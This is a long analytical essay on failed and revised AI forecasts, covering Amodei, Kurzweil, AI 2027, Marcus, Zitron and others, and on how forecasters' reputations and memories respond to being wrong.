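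### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* counts both forecasts as missed, because later public estimates at major companies were around 25% to 30%. It adds that the figure depends on the company and how people measure it.

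By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for those companies Amodei's 90% forecast was late rather than false. People usually quote the forecast without saying whose code he meant. It could also come true but matter less than it sounds. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links the forecast to a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

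Intelligibberish complains in *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) that Amodei staked nothing on the 90% forecast. Anthropic's customers don't seem to have minded the missed date. By early 2026 its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Programmers who used it every day could judge it for themselves, whatever Anthropic had promised.

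Investors, by contrast, are paying for what AI will do later. In March 2025 Fortune reported that forecasts by the heads of AI companies help to justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that many researchers regard the forecasts as marketing. It quoted Amodei saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". Less than a month of 2026 remains, but because he said only "could", he will not have been wrong if the year ends without it.

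### Kurzweil grades himself

Ray Kurzweil claims to have been right on 86% of 147 predictions he made. He counts 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by only a year or two. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, citing a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded the same list and arrived at 7%.

The 12 late predictions explain little of this gap, since Kurzweil's own figure would still be 78% without them. Most of the rest must come from how generously each grader reads a prediction. Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up", for instance by writing in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when it was rising by about 0.3 years worldwide and about 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil concluded from this that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year of life every year, so that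 people could in principle live indefinitely. In 2016 he expected the same thing by 2029, 18 years later than he had first predicted.

None of this did Kurzweil obvious harm. Diamandis introduced him as a Google director of engineering with "a high-hitting track record". Most readers won't check 147 predictions, so they tend to accept the first grade they see. His best-known AI forecast, human-level AI by 2029, has three years left. If it comes true, many people will take it as proof that he was right all along, though Denrell and Fang's study of economists suggests that one bold success is little guide to a forecaster's other predictions.

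### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. By the end of 2025, critics were already treating it as a failed forecast, although its predictions for 2027 could not be judged until the end of that year.

Part of the trouble was confusion between the mode and the median of a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at publication that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely. His median, the date by which he put the odds at even, had already moved to 2028. The median often falls later than the mode because AI might take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today. The team kept the scenario in 2027 partly because it would be "annoying to change".

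AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two men's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Some of the older entries are approximate:

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
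| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

The change in the last row drew the mockery. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Vice President JD Vance had mentioned the scenario, so its writers had some influence in Washington to lose. Early in 2026, the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that a leading expert had postponed the destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, complained that several articles compared his old mode with a new median or with a model's output, which made the change look bigger than it was.

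In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Then, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed themselves. They wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company would probably be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping. If METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model,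 the most aggressive one, had given this less than a 4% chance.

Critics mocked the team for expecting too much too soon, but a year later its own model turned out to have predicted too little progress. Nobody will know until the end of 2027 whether the original scenario was right, late or false. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published each revision with their reasons, and each one has given critics something to quote. Musk changes his dates without comment, and a forecaster who noticed the difference might conclude that it is safer not to explain revisions.

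### How much should a missed date count?

A forecaster who spreads probability over many dates should lose little credibility when any one of them passes without AGI. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 20% chance that it takes more than 60. If 60 years pass without it, even a skeptic who had been certain of that outcome would have given it only five times the probability that the forecaster did.

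Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs from evidence, an observer should multiply the odds in the rival's favor by at most five. If the observer had thought the two equally likely to be right, a factor of five would raise the rival's chance from 50% to 83%. That is a real loss, but the forecaster would keep a 17% chance of having had the better view. If the rival had given the long wait only 40%, the factor would be two.

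The possible loss grows quickly with confidence:

| Chance given to AGI by a certain date | Most that its failure should count against the forecaster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The factors multiply when forecasts fail one after another. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within two years, and repeats the forecast each time it fails, will have lost by a factor of up to 125 after three failures.

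By this standard, Musk's 2024 forecast should not have hurt his reputation much on its own, because he called it a guess and said "probably". If he meant 60%, its failure counts against him by a factor of 2.5 at most. His run of failed forecasts counts against him much more. Keenable lists six, starting with a coast-to-coast drive by a self-driving car that he had promised for 2017. Hinton allowed less for error by calling his forecast completely obvious.

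Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, so he gave about a 50% chance that the year would end without it. That outcome would count against him by a factor of two at most. Several newspapers still wrote as if he had confidently predicted 2027. Reporters rarely print a full range of probabilities, so a careful forecaster can be treated much like a reckless one. But his team titled its scenario "AI 2027", so it has some responsibility for what people remember.

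### Crying wolf

Failed forecasts may also harm people who never made them. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (April 2026), Marcus argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up by insisting that AGI was near. He thinks they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He suggests that this is partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or drones with no human in control. He also fears that after so many false alarms, nobody will listen when AGI does arrive.

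Marcus describes two harms that require opposite reactions from the audience. Officials who wanted the technology badly enough to fight over it had believed the forecasts too readily. The harm in the story of the boy who cried wolf came from people no longer believing him. Both could happen, perhaps to different audiences or one after the other, but Marcus offers no direct evidence for either. Hegseth had also heard about AI's power from the companies selling it, and might have behaved the same way if nobody had warned of its dangers.

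Defenders of AI safety reply that there have been hardly any false alarms about catastrophe. Their accusers seldom cite a specific failed prediction and often point to calls for regulation instead. Asking for rules in case a model turns out to be dangerous is different from predicting that it will be. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster. Hinton's forecast from the same year gave a range of five to 20 years, so no one can call it false before 2043.

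One defender asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong, and got none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many already sympathized, so the search was not very thorough. The replies did include some embarrassments, such as an accusation that the protest group StopAI had treated models no bigger than some already in use as a risk of sudden extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has avoided the problem by refusing to say when catastrophe will come, which also means his timing cannot be tested.

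This reply answers the charge about catastrophes better than the charge about dates. Marcus mostly complains that people promised AGI too soon, and several forecasts of progress by a specific date have failed. The clearest failures came from Musk and Amodei, who run AI companies, and audiences may not distinguish company heads from other forecasters. Amodei both sells AI and warns about it, so a listener who remembers the 90% forecast could reasonably discount both his promises and his warnings.

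No one has measured whether failed forecasts are making people discount warnings about AI. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, the cry wolf effect was only moderate even after dozens of false alarms, and most people have heard far fewer dated predictions about AGI. An earlier mistake is a better reason to discount a warning if it revealed something relevant about the person giving it. Hinton says he was wrong about radiologists partly because he didn't know what they do all day. That is a reason to doubt his forecast about call centers, but a much weaker reason to doubt his views on whether people can control a superintelligent machine.

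## How have prominent deep learning skeptics fared since language models advanced?

A *deep learning skeptic* argues that neural networks, or language models in particular, cannot reach general intelligence or will soon stop improving. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so if such arguments damage careers, the damage should be visible by now. Rough signs of it would be changes in the skeptics' jobs, funding, invitations and audiences, and in whether informed opponents still answer them. The signs are rough because the media wanted more AI commentators of every kind after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a skeptic may have gained readers despite being wrong.

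### Gary Marcus and the wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. He claimed less in the text than in the title, writing only that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". *Scaling* means improving a model by giving it more data and computing power. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that performance rose predictably as models grew. Marcus objected that this was an observed trend that might end, as the steady improvement of computer chips arguably had. He also objected that the researchers had measured how well models predict words rather than how well they understand them.

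His remedy was to combine neural networks with *symbol manipulation*, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as ordinary software does. He cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon for each game so players can't memorize it. A program that relied only on symbol manipulation beat the best neural networks by three to one.

The essay gave no date and named few abilities that AI would fail to gain, so it was hard to refute. But GPT-4 made its title look foolish a year later. Marcus had mocked the earlier model GPT-3 for continuing a story about a drink of cranberry and grape juice with the words "You are now dead." According to Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, GPT-4 correctly answered every such prompt that Marcus had published.

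In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, an early 2025 defense of the essay, Marcus wrote that nothing else of his had drawn ridicule from so many famous people, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he says that their mockery brings hate mail from their followers and that he often writes what he believes "at great personal cost".

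Marcus's public standing rose all the same. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, at the same hearing as Altman. *The New Yorker* put his book *Taming Silicon Valley* on its list of the best books of 2024. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, published Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path*, a respectful interview about his technical criticisms. In 2026 he was still disputing Musk's forecasts and those of AI safety advocates. He also had less to lose by offending the industry, since he is a retired professor who sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016. A young researcher who had published the same essay might have found it much harder to get a job at an AI laboratory.

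Marcus's defense is strongest on scaling. He says he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be, and GPT-4 was one of them. But by February 2025 OpenAI had released no model under the name GPT-5, and its most impressive new models worked by spending longer on each question. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had also begun to say that scaling might not keep producing gains. Marcus complains in *Five ways* that nobody who came to share this view gave him credit.

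Marcus's defense is weaker on symbols. He counts the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a partial success for symbol manipulation because its developers used explicit rules to check and reward its answers during training. But the finished model is still a neural network, so R1 is at least as good an example of deep learning continuing to work. Marcus concedes that he didn't anticipate in the essay how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might perform.

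Progress since then has also been faster than Marcus suggested. In December 2024 he speculated that it might slow for five years. Kelsey Piper wrote in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (The Argument, April 2026) that by almost every measure AI had improved much faster from 2024 to 2026 than from 2022 to 2024. Marcus was right that the field would need new methods, but it found some almost as soon as he declared the old ones exhausted.

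Some of Marcus's other warnings have held up better. He says he warned in 2022 that chatbots would contribute to suicides and other deaths, and that this began to happen the next year. In 2016 he warned that driverless cars would keep meeting unusual situations they couldn't handle, and eight years later most of the world still had no driverless cars.

His oldest warning dates from 1998. He told Hoffmann that he had trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks could copy even numbers that weren't in their training data, but they systematically failed on odd ones. He concluded that neural networks perform badly on anything too unlike their training data, and he says researchers at Apple later found much the same in language models.

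Marcus also admits that he was clearly wrong about Winograd schemas, which AI solved sooner than he had imagined. One of Yudkowsky's panelists had misjudged these pronoun puzzles too. But Marcus chose which of his forecasts to list, and most of them are warnings about flaws. An AI system can keep such flaws and still improve quickly, so being right about them is only weak evidence that he can judge the pace of progress.

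### Seven out of seven, or three and a quarter

In March 2024 Marcus made seven predictions about the AI industry for that year, and he later said that all seven had come true. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit in the AI safety community, for a critique. Habryka stated the opposite of each prediction and asked whether the original or its opposite better described what had happened. His scores add up to 3.25:

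| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| There will be seven to ten models as good as GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| There will be no massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| AI companies will fight price wars | 1 |
| No company will have much protection from competitors | 0.8 |
| Nobody will find a robust solution to invented facts | 1 |
| Lasting corporate adoption will be modest | 0 |
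| Profits will be modest, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 |

Habryka and Marcus disagreed most about the second prediction. Habryka gave it no credit because 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and he considered them a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. Marcus replied that nearly everyone had expected GPT-5 and that he had named it as his test so that people could check his prediction.

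Marcus deserves credit for correctly predicting that GPT-5 would not appear before 2025. In January 2024 one prediction market gave it a 76% chance of doing so. But he had also predicted no massive advance, and the rapid progress of the next two years makes Habryka's view of reasoning models look better than it did at the time. Some who joined the discussion in 2025 took Marcus's side, and one of them thought OpenAI had released the reasoning models mainly to distract investors.

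Habryka counted more than 20 models as good as GPT-4, from more than ten companies. Marcus said there had been only about two when he made the prediction, so even seven had surprised people. Habryka also pointed out that companies everywhere were adding AI to their products, and Marcus replied that trying something out is not the same as adopting it.

Habryka said a reasonable person might give Marcus four points, but thought five would be too generous. Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and asked for a balanced review of everything he had predicted since 1998. Someone else suggested he could avoid such arguments by making more precise predictions. Words like "massive" and "modest" leave a lot to the grader's judgment, which was also a problem when Kurzweil scored his own predictions at 86%. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids some of this trouble by attaching dates to his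 forecasts and grading them every year, and Marcus has bet against the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage on detailed terms.

The scoring doesn't seem to have changed many minds about Marcus. His admirers can cite the score of seven out of seven, and his critics the 3.25. But Habryka argued with him in detail, which people rarely do with someone they consider a crank.

### Casey Newton's two camps

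In December 2024, Casey Newton divided AI's critics into a "fake" camp and a "real and dangerous" camp as part of a broader case against skeptics in Platformer. To show that AI is real, he cited, among other evidence, ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Newton thought the "fake" camp focused on what AI does worst while engineers kept improving the best it can do.

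Newton quoted Scott Alexander to show how skeptics move from one claimed limit of AI to the next. Alexander describes somebody, usually Marcus, finding a simple task that a new model fails and saying that it requires true intelligence, until a later model does it easily. Marcus told Newton that companies train new models on the exact examples he publishes, so the models pass those but still fail slight variations.

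Newton wrote that he associated Marcus with the view that language models would soon fail like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked!* that he had never believed this. He had told Newton by email that AGI would come, though not soon, and he expected language models to survive as one tool among several. Newton's article also quotes Marcus as saying that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve".

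Many of Newton's readers were furious. Marcus collected some of their reactions, including one from Ed Zitron, who called Newton's rhetoric "disgraceful". Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* accused Newton of repeating the industry's talking points to slander critics. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane and several others said Newton had attacked a straw man.

Newton was right that the ceiling on AI capabilities would keep rising, but these critics gave him no credit for it. Hubert Dreyfus had a similar experience in the 1960s, when AI researchers ridiculed him for a mostly sound judgment. In both disputes, though, much of the anger was about how the writer had described other people. The reactions Marcus chose to reprint can't show what Newton's wider audience thought, and Newton still had a popular newsletter and a *New York Times* podcast.

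In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), the educator Benjamin Riley, who calls Marcus a friend, answered Newton by sorting skeptics into about nine groups. These included cognitive scientists who study how models reason, teachers who worry that students will stop thinking for themselves, and writers who object to AI art. In Riley's view, only one group comes close to thinking that AI is fake, and Zitron is its best-known member. When Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI, which belongs to the same group.

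Riley's list also shows how loosely people use the word "skeptic". It includes the programmer Simon Willison, who spends much of his time showing people how to use language models. Willison (2024) thought the label fitted him because he enjoys finding the models' weaknesses.

Simon's and Minsky's predictions hurt colleagues who had promised much less, and Zitron's may have a similar effect on other critics of AI. If a well-known skeptic says every few months that AI has stopped improving, people may also stop listening to critics who never said that and only want to discuss how chatbots affect schools.

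### Skeptics with narrower claims

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. Marcus notes with some irritation that LeCun, not he, said that language models "suck". LeCun forecasts stagnation only for language models. He believes that they will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, but he expects other kinds of neural network to succeed.

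LeCun has been wrong at least once about what language models can learn from text. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that no language model, not even a distant successor he jokingly called GPT-5000, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

The mistake did not put off investors. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which aims to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. The company raised about $1 billion in early 2026. LeCun had once told Marcus to stop criticizing deep learning without offering practical alternatives, and LeCun's investors are funding an alternative. They may also be paying for his forty years of achievements, so his success is weak evidence of how they would treat a skeptic who had only a forecast to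 offer.

François Chollet made his doubts about language models unusually easy to test. In 2019, while working at Google, he published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one grid of colored squares turning into another and has to work out the rule. He designed the puzzles so that memorizing earlier ones would help very little. Riley places him among scientists who think that AGI is possible but that enlarging language models alone won't produce it.

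For five years the results on Chollet's puzzles supported his skepticism, and as late as 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only about 5% of them. That December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved as many as 88%. Chollet immediately called this an important advance, though he denied that it amounted to AGI, and he soon published a harder set. By then he had left Google to start his own company. AI companies still advertise their scores on his tests. He seems to have gained respect for offering a test that a machine could pass, though he could also say that o3 was more than a larger language model.

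Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is best known for a 2021 paper, written with Timnit Gebru and others, that compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which string words together without reference to their meaning. Her main claim is about meaning, not how useful the models could become, so their progress doesn't straightforwardly refute it. She has kept her professorship, and in 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book for general readers.

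Timnit Gebru lost her job as a leader of Google's research on AI ethics in December 2020, in a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a paper she had co-written. Google said that it had accepted her resignation, and she said that it had fired her. The paper had not yet appeared, and it was mostly about the harms of large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training data, so she was not being punished for a failed forecast. Her case shows that people who criticize AI while working for a company that sells it can lose their jobs, whether or not they turn out to be right.

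Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They mainly criticized software that is supposed to predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Riley calls them moderates who like AI and think that fears of catastrophe have gone too far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they forecast that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because companies and governments change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. Progress in AI models alone can't show that this forecast is wrong, and it is much too early to judge it.

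Bender, Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that AI progress would stall, and Chollet and LeCun doubted a particular method. So although none of the six lost a career through a wrong prediction, their cases don't show that wrongly predicting a stall has no consequences.

### Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

According to The Argument, Zitron wrote in the summer of 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". Dan Luu's 2026 essay reviews Zitron's forecasts at length.

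Luu began his review after seeing a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's failed predictions. The post came from a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, so its author might have picked the worst ones. To get a fairer sample, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the original posts. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, usually in ways that made Zitron look worse, and predictions that events could not refute. He scored only those whose outcome was known.

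The Reddit post counted Zitron's prediction about OpenAI as a failure because the company did not collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original, in which Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI had raised the money. Luu gave Zitron neither credit nor blame, because a company that spends more than it earns will always have to do one or the other.

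Zitron's forecast about Google's chatbot Gemini is easier to check. According to TipRanks, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted 500 million people to use Gemini by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and said he meant Pichai. Willison cites Google figures showing that Gemini had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and more than 650 million by the autumn. In February 2026 Google announced 750 million, 50% above the target.

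Gemini's monthly user count, which had passed a billion by August 2026, is a generous figure. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* explains that it includes anyone who opened the app or website even once in a month. But it does not count use of Gemini inside Google's search engine or email.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints two more entries from Luu's list. Zitron said that Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers, was dying and would have to sell itself cheaply, and that even $10 billion was not a plausible price. Cursor sold for $60 billion in 2026. Asked when the AI bubble would burst, Zitron answered, "No later than Q2 2026", but that quarter ended without a crash.

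These three forecasts were about business. Zitron more often said that the models' abilities had already stopped improving. In January 2026 he wrote that the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", though Luu notes that Zitron had admitted to limited improvement by the middle of the year. In 2024 Zitron also wrote that generative AI was not getting much more efficient. By April 2026, according to The Argument, a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much as GPT-4 had at its release.

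Luu objects as much to Zitron's confidence as to his errors, and reads some of his forecasts as expressing at least 99.9999% certainty. By the standard in the previous section, a single failure at that level could count against a forecaster by a factor of up to a million. But Zitron never gave a number, and few readers would take a joke about firing Pichai as a probability. His fans may hear such remarks as part of the entertainment, in which case being wrong would damage his reputation with them far less than it would damage that of a forecaster who had said 99%.

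Luu expects that the review itself contains several errors. After page after page of bad arguments, he began to assume that any apparent mistake was Zitron's, which made it hard to stay careful. He corrected one error after a reader showed him that a prediction he took to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He thinks a proper review would need several people to score the predictions independently. Using ChatGPT to find predictions may also skew the sample toward spectacular failures, because people quote those more often than dull successes and the model was trained on what people write. The review therefore shows that several of Zitron's confident forecasts failed, but not what share of all his forecasts did.

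Other people have found simpler mistakes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee examined a spreadsheet from which Zitron had concluded that Anthropic's reported revenue did not add up. According to Luu, the spreadsheet counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. The figures added up once Lee corrected the dates. Riley classifies Lee as a skeptic too, one who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, so Zitron's critics are not all AI enthusiasts.

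### What Zitron's readers say

Luu read every major discussion of Zitron that he could find on two forums for programmers. Defenders often wrote, beneath comments that listed Zitron's errors, that critics attack his style and never his arguments. Others denied he had ever said that models could not improve, although he had said so repeatedly in 2024 and 2025. Some asked why nobody was complaining about the optimists who had been wrong. Luu had already written 34,000 words about the failures of futurists such as Kurzweil, and he points out that their mistakes do not make Zitron's less serious.

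After Luu published the review, some readers wrote to him that models had not improved since 2023 or 2024. Several wrongly said he worked for Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. These readers did not believe Zitron's forecast had failed, so they had no reason to think less of Zitron.

Tsai reprints a more thoughtful defense of Zitron by a reader of the forum Hacker News. The reader thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic will not earn enough to pay for their commitments, because many customers will switch to cheaper models. The reader also thinks that managers who don't understand AI are forcing it on their staff, and that losses could spread to insurers and lenders if companies build too many data centers. These are serious arguments, and some of them may prove right. But the reader does not claim that the models have stopped improving, so the best case for Zitron leaves out his prediction of stagnation.

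Piper also gives Zitron some credit. In 2024, when many companies admitted that AI was making no difference to their revenue, Piper thought it plausible that AI was a bubble, and Piper agrees that some promised data centers have been late. According to The Argument, Zitron's explanation has since changed. In 2024 and 2025 he said that businesses weren't using AI and that it wasn't worth much to them. Once many businesses were plainly paying for it, he began to allege that AI companies were lying about their revenue. Outsiders find it much harder to check an accusation of fraud than a claim about what a model can do, at least until a company publishes audited accounts.

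None of this has visibly hurt Zitron's career. A profile in *Wired*, quoted by Tsai, reported that his newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers, that his podcast had reached the top 20 technology shows on Spotify, and that he had a book on the way. Radio producers called him when they needed someone to discuss the AI bubble. He also runs a public relations firm, and told *Wired* that his attacks on the AI industry had not cost it any business. His paid newsletter costs $70 a year and usually runs 10,000 to 18,000 words a week, according to his *The AI Hater's Manifesto* of August 2026.

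The subscriber counts for Zitron in *Wired* and The Argument predate Luu's review, so they can't show whether the review drove anyone away. They also don't separate paying subscribers from free ones. But several of his forecasts with specific dates had already failed when those counts were made, and his audience was still large. The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai also quotes, finds it frustrating that the media keep choosing Zitron to speak for skeptics when more accurate skeptics are available.

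Zitron, who complains that skeptics face a double standard, has a general answer to people who say he keeps getting the timing wrong. In *Premium*, published on November 20, 2026, he writes that one way investors and the media silence doubters is by telling anyone who calls a bubble early that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". This is a fair complaint about bubbles, which people can recognize without knowing when they will burst, but it doesn't defend his claim that the models had stopped improving, which was about the present and was false when he made it.

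### Skeptics who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), doubted for decades that machines would soon think. In that book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry, but Deep Blue could only play chess. In June 2022 he still argued that GPT-3 had no idea what it was saying, and published its absurd answers to absurd questions as evidence.

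A year later he told an interviewer that the speed of progress had caught him off guard and that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He now feared that AI would soon leave human beings far behind, and the thought depressed him. The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks devoted a column to his change of mind, and other people who worried about AI quoted him widely. The admission probably increased his influence among them, because they valued the testimony of a former skeptic. Public memory of a failed forecast had little to do with this, since few people had kept track of his predictions.

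The journalist Dylan Matthews admitted his error more fully in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), writing that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". In 2015 he had attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and was taken aback by how many people were talking about the dangers of AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people.

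Matthews had dismissed a possibility without giving it a date or a probability, which is not quite the same as predicting a stall. He now thinks he relied too much on the silence of respectable institutions, assuming that mainstream computer scientists and insurers would already be preparing if AI were going to matter so much. He had also disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He sincerely treated the experts' lack of alarm as evidence, rather than shading his forecast to please anyone, as forecasters do in the herding models. It was poor evidence because most of those experts had not foreseen the success of deep learning either.

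Matthews concludes that he should trust the people who took AI seriously early on. He cites forecasts for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose main error was underestimating how much AI companies would earn. He also cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, when it was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. These forecasts are better evidence than a single bold success because they include several numbers that people could check. Still, Matthews chose the examples, and the same community includes people whose forecasts of rapid progress failed. He acknowledges that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, did badly.

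Most of the effective altruists Matthews knew thought his original article was very bad, and Scott Alexander wrote a persuasive rebuttal. Matthews, who describes himself as deeply averse to conflict, was sad about the reaction. Afterward, the organizers stopped letting journalists quote people at their conferences by default. But he kept writing for Vox for years, and he now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy.

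Because of that job, his confession is a poor test of whether audiences reward people for admitting mistakes. His colleagues already believed what he was conceding, and several people had commented on a draft, so he risked little by telling his colleagues they had been right. The confession may have lowered his standing with critics of AI, who could say he had just adopted his employer's opinions, though he may have wanted the job because he had changed his mind.

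Zitron would be taking a much bigger risk. If he admitted that the models had improved a great deal and that he had been wrong to deny it, he would be telling subscribers that the work they pay for had misled them. Some might admire him for it, as people came to like Metcalfe for eating his column, but Metcalfe's income did not depend on predicting the collapse of the internet. The skeptics who admit their errors may therefore be mostly those who have little to lose, which would make such admissions look safer than they are for everyone else.

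## Which failed AI forecasts are remembered, and does forgetting keep stagnation calls coming?

If people forget failed predictions of stagnation more easily than failed predictions of progress, skeptics can predict stagnation again with little pressure to admit past mistakes and little damage to their reputations. That might be why such predictions keep returning. Psychologists have measured how people misremember their own forecasts, though not forecasts about AI. Several websites now collect failed AI forecasts, and their contents show which ones people bother to record.

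### How people remember their own forecasts

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how well they foresaw it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, showed how it distorts memory. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli university students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong or an agreement on a joint space program. Two weeks to several months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to repeat their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then said which events they believed had happened.

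About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The bias was much weaker for events they thought had not happened. For these, 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, a result that could easily be due to chance.

The lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers give a rough idea of how large the errors were. A student who had given an event a 20% chance, and later thought it had happened, would typically remember saying about 61%. A student who had given an event an 80% chance, and later thought it had not happened, would typically remember saying about 57%. The two forecasts were equally wrong, but the remembered figure shifted by 41 points for the low one and 23 for the high one.

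If AI forecasters remember the same way, a skeptic who gave an ability a 20% chance will believe, once it arrives, that they had thought it likely. An optimist who gave an ability an 80% chance will still remember expecting it if it fails to arrive. Skeptics would then learn less from their mistakes than optimists. But the difference might not carry over to AI. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that Nixon's trips produced less than many observers had expected, so the students may have remembered being surprised by what did not happen. They also suggest that people pay little attention to reports that something did not happen, which could be true of any subject.

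Experts misremember forecasts in their own field, too. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*, Philip Tetlock describes asking experts in 1988 how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers. On average, they remembered a figure 31 percentage points too high, and one who had said 20% remembered 70%. Experts who had expected the party to keep its power, which was something like a stagnation call, remembered being much less wrong than they were. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, were less prone to this than hedgehogs, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

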